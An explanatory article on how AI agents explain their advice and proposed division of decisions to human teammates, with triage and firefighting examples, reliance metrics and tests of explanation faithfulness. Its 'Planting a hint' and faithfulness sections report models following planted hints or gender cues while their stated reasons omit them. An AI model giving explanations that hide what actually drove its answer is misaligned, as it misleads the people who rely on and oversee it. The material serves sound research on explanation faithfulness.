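# How AI Agents Explain Their Advice and Their Proposed Division of Decisions to Human Teammates

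## Advice, allocation and explanation in teams of people and agents

A human-agent team is a group of people and artificial agents that pursue a common goal and divide the work. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 empirical studies, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use "agent" to mean an autonomous system, either a program or a robot, that can perceive its environment, reason about it and act in it. They argue that in medicine and aviation, people must keep the final authority and agents should pass complex or ambiguous decisions to them. One reason is accountability. Another is that agents do badly on cases unlike their training data and miss context that nobody wrote down.

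An agent can help people in two ways while leaving them the final say. It can give advice, which is a recommendation on a decision that the person makes. It can also propose a decision allocation, which assigns a particular decision to the person or to the agent. The person may ask why the agent recommended an option or why it proposed an allocation, and these questions need different answers.

In a hospital emergency unit during a pandemic, a doctor and an agent sort arriving patients into intensive care, the general ward or treatment at home. This example follows a research simulation from *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021). A patient comes in with moderate symptoms, the agent recommends a ward bed, and the doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation. Then two patients arrive who both need intensive care, but only one bed is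 free there. This time the agent makes no recommendation. It proposes that the doctor decide about these two, and it continues placing the others.

If the doctor asks why the agent recommended the ward, a useful answer covers the severity of the patient's symptoms, the patient's fitness, and the chances of survival with each form of care. If she asks why the agent left the next decision to her, she needs to know what about that decision made the agent hand it over, and more facts about symptoms will not help much. Here, the agent handed it over because choosing between two people for one bed calls on moral values, which the agent has no means of weighing.

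Van der Waa and colleagues treat explaining advice, explaining an allocation and explaining a decision as three separate tasks. In the third, the agent has kept a case for itself and explains why it intends, for example, to send the patient home, while the doctor can still step in. The explanation might be worded the same as one for advice, but a doctor who is too busy to read advice still has to make the decision herself, whereas the agent's intended decision goes ahead without her.

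An allocation can also be wrong even when the advice would have been right. The agent may choose a sensible bed in a case it should have passed to the doctor, or it may have good reasons to pass her a case without having any view on the outcome. A convincing explanation of why the agent chose a bed therefore doesn't show that the right party is deciding.

### Three team designs

Van der Waa and colleagues set out three ways of organising such a team.

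In data-driven decision support, the agent advises and a person, such as a doctor, makes every decision. The agent has learned from earlier cases or from watching other doctors, so it needs no explicit model of moral values. To judge whether to follow a recommendation, the doctor needs to know how confident the agent is, which facts it used, and, if she is about to choose differently, why it did not recommend her choice. The next section describes the types of explanation that provide this information. The doctor's workload does not fall, because she still decides every case and must also read the explanations. The advice may also sway her without her noticing. The design is useless when decisions are needed faster than a person can make them.

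In dynamic task allocation, the agent proposes case by case who decides, and the person can change the assignment, which is called reallocation. The agent's model of human values has to be good enough to recognise a moral decision, but not to resolve one. Van der Waa and colleagues consider recognition the less demanding requirement. The agent in their simulation used a simple test. It scored every patient on symptoms and on priorities the doctor had stated beforehand, and when two patients with equal scores competed for one bed, it assigned the decision to the doctor.

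The doctor now needs more kinds of information than under the advice design. She needs to know why the agent assigned certain cases to her and, for the cases it keeps, what it intends to do and why it saw no moral question in them. Mistakes about the cases it keeps are more worrying, because nothing draws her attention to a case that never reaches her list. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that if the agent's model of values is poor and its explanations are also inaccurate, it will make moral decisions it was not designed to make, and the people in the team will be unable to tell.

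*Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it may be hard to tell the easy cases from the hard ones. In its version of the triage task, each round has three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and sixteen patients. Giving an intensive-care bed to someone with moderate symptoms can mean that a severely ill patient who arrives later gets none. A placement that looks routine when the agent makes it can therefore leave the doctor with a dilemma later.

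Supervised autonomy gives the agent the most control. The person states her values in advance, the agent makes all the decisions, including the moral ones, and the person watches and corrects her instructions before the next round. Van der Waa and colleagues intend it for tasks such as missile defence, where people are too slow, or underground search and rescue, where communication is too unreliable for direct control. An explanation comes too late to change the decision it describes, but it shows the supervisor how her stated values turn into decisions, so that she can give better instructions next time. For example, when patients in the simulation tied for the last bed, the autonomous agent gave it to the first one, which a supervisor may want to correct.

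### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the agent, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with the agent's output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

How much people trust an adviser often does not match how much they rely on the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) states that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived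 risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A doctor with a full waiting room may leave every allocation unchanged because she trusts the agent, or because she has not had time to check them.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing how people act on an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements about an AI adviser on a seven-point scale. Average trust was nearly the same among those who saw no explanations (4.45) and those who did (4.40), yet the participants with explanations more often switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct advice (39% of the time against 30%).

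The four statements also combine different aspects of trust. One is about whether the AI provides reliable support, and another is about whether it has the participant's best interests in mind. Some studies separate these into capacity trust, which concerns competence, and moral trust, which concerns ethics and sincerity.

Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance, so more reliance is not in itself an improvement.

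### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues object to measuring this by counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, because such counts do not separate good judgment of the advice from coincidence. If the doctor had already chosen the ward before the agent recommended it, her agreement does not show whether she relied on the agent.

Their remedy is to have the person answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. They then discard the cases in which the advice merely confirms the first answer, and compute two rates from those in which one party was right and the other wrong:

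- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Both rates run from 0 to 1. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each, but Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to do so in practice. Relative AI reliance below 1 means underreliance, and relative self-reliance below 1 means overreliance.

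Suppose a doctor and an agent judge the same 100 patients, and each patient has one correct placement. Both get 60 patients right, only the agent gets another 20 right, only the doctor gets another 10 right, and both get the remaining 10 wrong. Alone, the doctor would get 70 right and the agent 80. Suppose also that the doctor always keeps a right answer when the agent agrees, and never finds the right answer when both have missed it. The table gives the number of correct final answers for two patterns of reliance.

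| Doctor's first answer | Agent's advice | Cases | Correct with AI reliance 0.6, self-reliance 0.7 | Correct with AI reliance 0.8, self-reliance 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **79** | **80** |

Accuracy has barely changed, but the doctor's behaviour is very different. She now rejects right advice 4 times instead of 8, and gives up a right answer for wrong advice 6 times instead of 3. For those 6 patients, the team made a mistake that the doctor alone would have avoided. Schemmer and colleagues think this matters ethically, since a person whom an AI has talked out of a correct judgement is in a different position from one who would have been wrong anyway.

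*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were better at taking good advice (higher relative AI reliance) when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features mattered. However, people given explanations with examples were worse at resisting bad advice (lower relative self-reliance) than people given no explanation.

Neither pattern in the table gives the team more than the 80 correct answers the agent gets alone. Complementary performance means that the team does better than both the person alone and the agent alone, so here it requires at least 81 correct answers. If *r* is relative AI reliance and *s* is relative self-reliance, the team gets 60 + 20*r* + 10*s* answers correct, up to a maximum of 90. At *r* = 0.8, the doctor would need an *s* above 0.4, and she falls just short. At *r* = 0.6, she would need an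 *s* above 0.8. Accepting all the advice without thinking also gives 80, so a team can have respectable accuracy even when the person contributes nothing.

Some authors, including Schoeffer and colleagues, use a less strict definition of complementarity, which requires only that the final decisions be better than those of the AI alone. When the agent is weaker than the person, a team can meet this definition and still do worse than the person alone. If the doctor alone got 85 right, the agent 80 and the team 83, the team would count as complementary even though the doctor would have done better without the agent.

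The kind of mistakes an agent makes partly determines whether its explanations can help a team reach complementary performance. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could spot, from systematic ones. If all the errors were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever party is more accurate on average, and reading explanations case by case would not help. Explanations can help people detect systematic errors. For example, a doctor could learn to correct an agent that always underrates a certain symptom, provided the explanation lets her see that it does.

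The two-answer procedure also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have committed to it. They instead study decisions in which the advice is on the screen from the start. The two rates cannot be measured in that setting, so they compare accuracy with adherence, the percentage of recommendations that the person follows. They imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, one by lowering adherence from 50% to 30% and the other by raising it to 90%. Their method therefore also separates behaviour from results, but it classifies people differently, because it counts them as overreliant when they follow a larger share of the recommendations than the share that is correct. If the 100 cases in the table had only two possible answers each, the doctor's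 final answer would match the agent's in 85 cases under the first pattern and in 92 under the second. Both figures exceed the 80 cases in which the agent is correct, so she would count as overreliant both times, even though under the first pattern most of her avoidable mistakes came from rejecting good advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. It finds three competing views of what appropriate reliance is and no agreement on how to measure it, so experiments are hard to compare unless they report the same measure.

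### Meaningful human control

All of these measures come from research on advice and require a correct answer. There may be no correct answer in the case of the two patients and the single bed, and dynamic task allocation sends such cases to the doctor. Scoring the allocation itself is even harder. Overreliance would mean leaving the agent a decision that the doctor should have made, and underreliance would mean taking back a decision that the agent would have handled well. To count either, a researcher would have to know how both the doctor and the agent would have decided each case, and whose decision was better.

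Researchers who study moral decisions in teams often ask about meaningful human control, a condition in which people understand and can influence a system well enough to be responsible for what it does. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be accountable for a war crime committed by a machine. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group's view that such control requires people to make informed choices in time to influence the system. These two requirements conflict in an emergency unit, where explanations make the doctor better informed but take up her limited time.

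The triage researchers also draw on a philosophical account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which sets two conditions. The system must respond to people's moral reasons (tracking), and someone who designed or works with it must have a proper moral understanding of what it does (tracing). An agent that favoured married patients when the doctor and the guidelines rejected that criterion would fail the tracking condition. If neither the doctor nor the designers had understood that it might do so, it would also fail the tracing condition.

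Neither condition obliges the doctor to approve every placement. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that people can exercise control beforehand, by laying down when the agent may act and how, as long as they can prevent moral violations and take responsibility for the outcome. To test whether a team meets that standard, they propose measuring three components:

- **Subjective control** is the control that the person feels. They measure it by questionnaire and by showing participants some of their earlier decisions and asking whether they are still content with them.
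- **Normative control** concerns official guidelines. A medical expert judges which placements comply.
- **Moral control** concerns the person's own values. Participants state their priorities before working with the agent, and the researchers check each placement against them.

These measures are indirect, as Van den Bosch and colleagues concede. A team may comply with the guidelines by luck, without anyone being in control. Other scholars doubt that phrases such as "informed decision" or "sufficient information" can ever be precise enough to test. Van den Bosch and colleagues reply that the terms need to be worked out in concrete tasks. That is a fair answer for triage, but it leaves open how far the results apply to other work.

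People can also feel more in control than they are. Under dynamic task allocation, the doctor may feel in charge because she can take back any patient, but Van der Waa and colleagues caution that she may not have time to do this well. The health professionals who tried their simulation seldom read the explanations that would have shown them when to take a patient back.

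## How an agent can explain its advice

Each question a doctor may have about a recommendation calls for a different type of explanation, and software computes each type differently. A language model can answer all of these questions in ordinary prose, but it is hard to check whether the answers accurately describe the model that wrote them.

### Confidence

A confidence explanation shows how likely the agent's advice is to be right. Most prediction models produce a number for each option, such as 0.80 for the ward and 0.15 for intensive care, and the agent can display the highest one. The doctor can treat that number as the probability that the advice is right only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the recommendations it makes with 80% confidence are right. Checking calibration requires a record of past cases with known outcomes.

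A calibrated agent can still be unhelpful. The agent in the earlier example placed 80 of 100 patients correctly. If it reported 80% confidence for every patient, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor could not tell which 20 placements to question. To help the doctor, the agent's confidence has to be higher for correct recommendations than for wrong ones.

People often estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, ten times each. All six were more consistent than accurate. MedGemma, Google's medical model, was 96% consistent and 87% accurate, and the weakest model, OpenBioLLM, was 73% consistent and 55% accurate. A doctor who treated a model's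 consistency as its confidence would have overestimated its accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model.

Van der Waa and colleagues would also like the agent to explain why it is confident, by reviewing its decisions in similar situations. Since that explanation takes time to read, they suggest a minimal version that gives only the number of those situations in which the agent was right.

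### Feature contributions

A feature contribution is the amount by which one input raised or lowered the agent's output in a given case. Feature contributions show which facts counted and in which direction.

The best-known way to compute contributions is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the agent's output for this patient and its average output for all patients.

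Suppose that the agent uses *M* inputs. Let v(*S*) be its average output when the inputs in a set *S* have this patient's values and the others vary as they do among patients in general. The contribution of input *j* is then:

φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*. The second bracket is the change in the average output when the value of *j* becomes known in addition to the values in *S*. The Shapley value is therefore the change that *j* makes, averaged over all the orders in which the input values could become known.

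When inputs interact, the contribution of each depends on the order in which they are considered. For example, an agent might recommend intensive care only for patients who are both severely ill and fit enough for the treatment. Half of all patients meet each condition, independently of the other, so a quarter get the recommendation. For a patient who meets both, learning about the illness first raises the chance of a recommendation from 0.25 to 0.5, and then learning about the fitness raises it to 1. In the opposite order, fitness adds 0.25 and illness adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a contribution of 0.375, and these add up to 0.75, the full increase from 0.25 to 1.

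With 20 inputs, there are more than a million sets to consider, so programs usually estimate the values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which proposed a form of the method known as SHAP, offers several ways to do this.

None of this averaging is necessary if the model is linear and its inputs are independent of each other. The change v(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − v(*S*) is then the same for every *S*, and because the weights sum to 1, the formula shrinks to a coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves:

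φⱼ = βⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

### A worked triage case

Van der Waa and colleagues published a scoring rule simple enough to work through by hand. In their simulation, it controlled the agents that allocated decisions or acted alone, but it could also generate advice.

Severe symptoms score 3, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1. The doctor says beforehand whether she wants to prioritise patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. Each priority she states adds 0.25 to a patient's score if the patient meets it and subtracts 0.25 otherwise. Patients who score 2.5 or more go to intensive care, those who score at least 1.5 go to the ward, and the rest go home.

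Suppose the doctor has prioritised people under 60, medical staff, women and people with children. A man of 45 arrives with average symptoms. He has no medical job and no children, so he meets one priority and fails three. His score is 2 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 1.5, which is just enough for a ward bed.

In calculating the contributions, each demographic input is +1 or −1 and has a coefficient of 0.25. The calculation assumes that half of all patients meet each priority, that the three symptom levels are equally common, and that the inputs are independent. The mean is then 0 for each demographic input and 2 for symptoms.

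| Input | This patient | Contribution to the score | Care if only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Average | 0 | Mild: home (0.5). Severe: intensive care (2.5) |
| Age | Under 60 | +0.25 | 60 or over: home (1.0) |
| Profession | Not medical | −0.25 | Medical: ward (2.0) |
| Gender | Man | −0.25 | Woman: ward (2.0) |
| Family | No children | −0.25 | Children: ward (2.0) |

A feature list would contain the first three columns. Symptoms carry the most points but contribute nothing, because this patient's symptoms equal the average. If most patients that day had mild symptoms and the mean was 1.4, the same symptoms would contribute +0.6. A doctor who does not know which patients the agent is comparing this patient with could wrongly conclude that it ignored how ill the patient was.

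The four demographic facts all have contributions of the same size, but changing only one of them would change the decision. The patient stays on the ward if his profession, gender or family situation is changed, but goes home if he is made 60 or over, which reverses the one positive rule. The feature list doesn't show this difference because the contributions describe the score, while the doctor cares about whether the patient gets a bed.

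Another problem is that the definition above can credit an input the agent doesn't use, because real inputs are rarely independent. For example, an agent might use a patient's age but not their profession. Most working nurses are under 60, so learning that a patient is a working nurse changes the output one would expect from the agent. Profession therefore receives part of the credit.

Van der Waa and colleagues also warn that people interpret feature lists differently, that the lists can be unreliable or even manipulated, and that they do not explain why a feature mattered. For example, the doctor cannot tell from "under 60: +0.25" that the number came from her own answer to a questionnaire. The researchers still consider such lists useful for finding bias, and this one would at least show her that gender and family were part of the score.

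### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation gives the reason an agent recommended one option rather than another. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the advice to change. Software can produce both by altering the inputs, running the agent again, and looking for a small change that alters the output. For a contrastive explanation, the change has to lead to the alternative the person named.

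For the 45-year-old, the agent could explain that it recommended the ward rather than home because he is under 60, and that at 60 or over he would have scored 1.0. This supplies what the feature list left out. But the last column of the table contains another true explanation, which sounds medical and doesn't mention his age: he got the ward rather than home because his symptoms are average rather than mild.

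The same choice arises if the doctor asks why the patient did not get intensive care. Severe symptoms would have put him there, and so would reversing any two of the three negative demographic facts. A 45-year-old mother with the same symptoms would therefore have got an intensive-care bed. Whoever decides which changes the agent displays also decides whether the doctor finds this out. Displaying every change that would alter the outcome avoids the problem, but it takes longer to read.

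To give a contrastive explanation, the agent also has to know which alternative the person has in mind. According to van der Waa and colleagues, agents cannot yet infer this reliably from an open question such as "Why this decision?" in a task as complex as moral triage. Contrastive explanations therefore suit situations where there are only two options, the alternative is always the same, or the person has enough time to name it. The problem is smaller when a doctor is about to go against the agent's advice, because the alternative is her own choice.

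Both types describe only how the agent would have responded to a different patient. The next section covers consequence explanations, which describe what would happen to this patient on the ward or at home.

### Similar past cases

An example-based explanation shows a doctor what happened with earlier patients like the current one. Software measures how similar each earlier patient is to the current one, for instance by counting the inputs on which they differ, and displays the closest matches. The doctor can then compare the patients herself without having to interpret statistics.

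Her conclusion depends on which cases the agent shows her. Among patients who differ from the 45-year-old in only one demographic fact, those with a different profession, gender or family situation went to the ward, and those aged 60 or over went home. His placement would look secure if the agent showed her three of the ward patients, but arbitrary if it showed her a 60-year-old man with the same symptoms who was sent home. All four patients are equally similar to him if similarity is measured by counting differences.

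Past cases also show what someone decided, and that decision may have been wrong. The advising agent in van der Waa and colleagues' study learned from ten people without medical expertise, who each placed 16 patients with no limit on beds. If the agent used those cases as examples, a doctor who is short of beds would see how lay people placed patients when beds were unlimited.

### Free-text reasons and faithfulness

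A language model writes its reasons the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It may write them before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, or afterwards, when a user asks. The method is flexible because the user can ask about anything and follow up on the reply. However, nothing in it ensures that the reasons match what led to the answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself cannot ensure this, however convincing the explanation.

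An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the agent's output. A faithful explanation for the 45-year-old would have to mention his age. "Moderate symptoms call for observation on the ward" would convince more doctors, but it omits his age, which decided his case. A doctor who hears about his age may well reject the advice, and a good explanation of questionable advice should lead her to do so. An explanation that sounds equally sensible for good and bad advice cannot help her tell them apart.

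Agents without a language model can also give unfaithful explanations. In the triage simulation, the ten people who supplied the data also rated how much each fact about a patient had mattered to them, and the researchers used these ratings to write the advising agent's feature lists by hand. The agent recommended the most popular type of care still available. The lists fairly represented the reasons people gave, but the agent did not use those reasons to choose its recommendations.

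In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, 100 times which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a man of 54 and the other a woman of 26, each with a short list of personal strengths. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations referred to the applicants' traits, skills and ages, but never to gender.

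To turn this comparison into a measure, they estimate how much the model's answers shift when each concept in a question, such as age or gender, changes. They also estimate how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two sets of numbers, so a model scores well if its explanations cite concepts with large effects more often than those with small ones.

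Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked ten lay people and five physicians to assess three commercial models' answers to 30 medical questions from the public. The lay people rated all three models about equally well, while the physicians saw clear differences. But the physicians judged accuracy, logic and completeness, which an explanation can have without reflecting what produced the answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds.

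### Removing the reasons a model cites

One way to test an explanation is to delete a cited reason from the question and ask again. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that reason.

Bolla and colleagues asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind each answer, usually five, then removed these concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The rate was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, and highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. The models had to quote a phrase from the question in each reasoning step, and the researchers then blanked out that phrase. About 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

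Both teams suspect that the models often add plausible reasons to an answer they have reached in some other way. The figures fit that suspicion but don't prove it, because a decision can rest on several facts without depending on any single one. In the triage case, a list of all five inputs would be a completely truthful account of the 45-year-old's score, but it would get only 2 out of 5, or 40%, because only his symptoms and his age change the recommendation on their own. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time misses such combinations and therefore underestimates how much the steps matter.

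The same point may explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed 39.8% of answers when the model had been wrong, but only 21.2% when it had been right. They take the difference as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But right answers are more common on easy questions, where plenty of evidence usually points the same way and losing one fact makes little difference. A model that is unsure may also change its answer on a second attempt whatever the researchers delete. Bolla and colleagues themselves describe the test as a measure of how sensitive the output is, not of what happens inside the model.

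If a model cites a symptom to explain its advice, the doctor should not assume that the advice would have been different without that symptom.

Agreement between two models is also little reassurance. On average, a pair of models in this study gave the same answer to 81% of the questions, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Differences in wording may explain part of this gap, since even a single model's cited concepts overlapped by no more than about 14% when it answered the same question again.

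### Planting a hint

In a second kind of test, researchers give the model a reason to change its answer by adding a hint to the question. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, acknowledge hints that change their answers. Hints pointing to a wrong answer were added to 498 multiple-choice questions. Some attributed the answer to a Stanford professor or to the model's own reply in an earlier conversation, and others presented it as coming from the grading system or a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. By hint type, it was 79.4% for the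 stolen key, 53.9% for the professor, and 35.5% for the supposed earlier reply.

These percentages depend on the method of judging. Young's main figures come from a single language model that read the reasoning. A combination of keyword search and a panel of three other models gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases.

People who work with an agent may see only its final answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The cause may be more ordinary, since the prompt asked for a choice between four options and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a doctor who saw only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

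In the medical test by Afolabi and colleagues, the hint stated that a certain option was correct. When the hint was false, the three models still chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases, but followed it as readily as the other two did. An explanation can therefore be honest about a bad influence without making the advice better, although it gives the doctor a chance to notice the influence.

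Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text must omit most of what happens inside a large model, so a missing hint does not show that the stated reasoning was irrelevant. In cases that had failed the hint test, they replaced the model's reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the reasoning had affected the answer in those cases.

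Three small models also made repeated attempts. One had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once within 16 attempts, while the other two had a chance below 50%. Further attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is sound, but it is of little help to a teammate, who normally reads one explanation rather than sixteen. If that explanation omits the fact that decided the case, it will mislead her whether it is unfaithful or only incomplete.

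How much to trust the reasoning may depend on how hard the question is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and that when a model doesn't need it, the model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Consistent with this, cited reasons mattered more on harder questions in the removal test by Bolla and colleagues, though only 23 of their questions counted as hard.

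### Predicting what the model will do

A third kind of test measures whether an explanation helps readers predict how the model will respond to a slightly different case. An explanation that reports the model's real criteria should make those predictions more accurate. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the data, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in no more than two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

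gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations would remove 0.09 of an error rate of 0.30, a gain of 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not work out.

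The explanations were still far from complete, and between 5% and 15% of them misled all five predictors, with the highest rates among the smallest models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men. Many readers would have found the stated principle convincing, but it did not help predict the second decision.

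These results are more favourable than those of the removal tests but do not contradict them, because explanations can improve predictions on average even if many of the individual reasons in them are unnecessary. The predictors were language models, so the study does not show whether people would gain as much.

Researchers could try looking inside a model instead of relying on its own account. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal concepts that are active when a model reasons in writing with those active when it answers directly. Overlap between the two did not show that the shared concepts drove the answer, so the researchers had to test this by removing the concepts from the model's internal processing and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell.

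Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that translate a model's internal states into words or lists of features. They gave the output to a second language model, which had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. With any of the tools, the second model predicted no better than it did from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the fact in question and the behaviour, but almost never whether one had caused the other.

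Editing the prompt and running the model again worked much better. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

A doctor can use the same method if the agent lets her edit a case. She could re-enter the 45-year-old man as a 65-year-old and see whether his age affects the advice, without having to trust the agent's explanation. However, this only tests the changes she thinks of trying.

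## How an agent can explain who should decide

When an agent proposes that the doctor decide about a patient, its reason concerns the doctor as well as the patient. She may be responsible for such decisions, be more likely to get them right, or have time to make them. She often knows more about these things than the agent does, so she can dispute the explanation for reasons unrelated to the patient.

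*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) proposes that a robot's explanation of how it divides decisions with a human operator should make her aware of moral questions without biasing her decision. These aims can conflict, because a vivid description of what is at stake may also push her towards one option.

The article uses four terms from signal detection theory to classify the operator's responses when the robot keeps a decision. If the decision is morally sensitive, taking it over is a hit and leaving it to the robot is a miss. If it is not, taking it over is a false alarm and leaving it is a correct rejection. Misses damage human control the most. But an operator could avoid every miss by taking over every decision, and then the robot would be no help to her, so the explanation has to help her recognize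 which decisions are morally sensitive.

### Moral sensitivity

One reason to leave a decision to a person is that it is morally sensitive, meaning that it can affect someone's welfare, rights or values. The argument is that she should bear the responsibility, whether or not she would decide better than the agent.

For *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) built simulated firefighting robots that allocate decisions on this basis. As a robot searches a burning office building, four kinds of decision come up: whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire, whether to put out a fire or evacuate people first, whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim.

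Firefighters in Rotterdam told the researchers which features of a situation mattered most. The researchers then described situations to 54 people, who rated how morally sensitive each situation was on a scale from 0 to 6 and explained which changes would have changed their rating. The researchers used the resulting 1,153 data points to fit a linear equation for each kind of decision.

The same people rated how comfortable they would be if the robot decided, from −3 to +3. On average, comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers treated this as the appropriate point for handing a decision to the person, and built two agents, one with a lower threshold and one with a higher one. The cautious agent hands over every decision that scores above 3.5, and the more autonomous agent hands over only those above 5.0. The person can reallocate any decision.

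The equation for rescuing a critically injured victim is:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × (minutes until the building may collapse) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the fire is near the victim)

Suppose the temperature is above the safety threshold and the fire is near the victim. The score then depends only on the time left:

| Minutes to collapse | Score | Cautious agent (3.5) | More autonomous agent (5.0) |
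|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.99 | Keeps the decision | Keeps the decision |
| 30 | 4.49 | Hands it over | Keeps the decision |
| 15 | 5.24 | Hands it over | Hands it over |

The first row is hypothetical because in the simulation the temperature rises above the threshold only when 50 minutes are left. In the second row, the two agents disagree about who should decide. There are three ways to explain it.

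#### Feature contributions

Verhagen and colleagues calculated feature contributions with SHAP, the method based on Shapley values, which compares each case with an average one. For illustration, suppose that on average 60 minutes are left, that the temperature is low in half of all cases, and that the fire is near the victim in half of them. The average score is then 2.275, and the contributions are:

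| Feature | This case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to collapse | 30 | +1.500 |
| Temperature | Above the safety threshold | +0.955 |
| Distance from victim to fire | Small | −0.240 |
| **Score, including the average** | | **4.490** |

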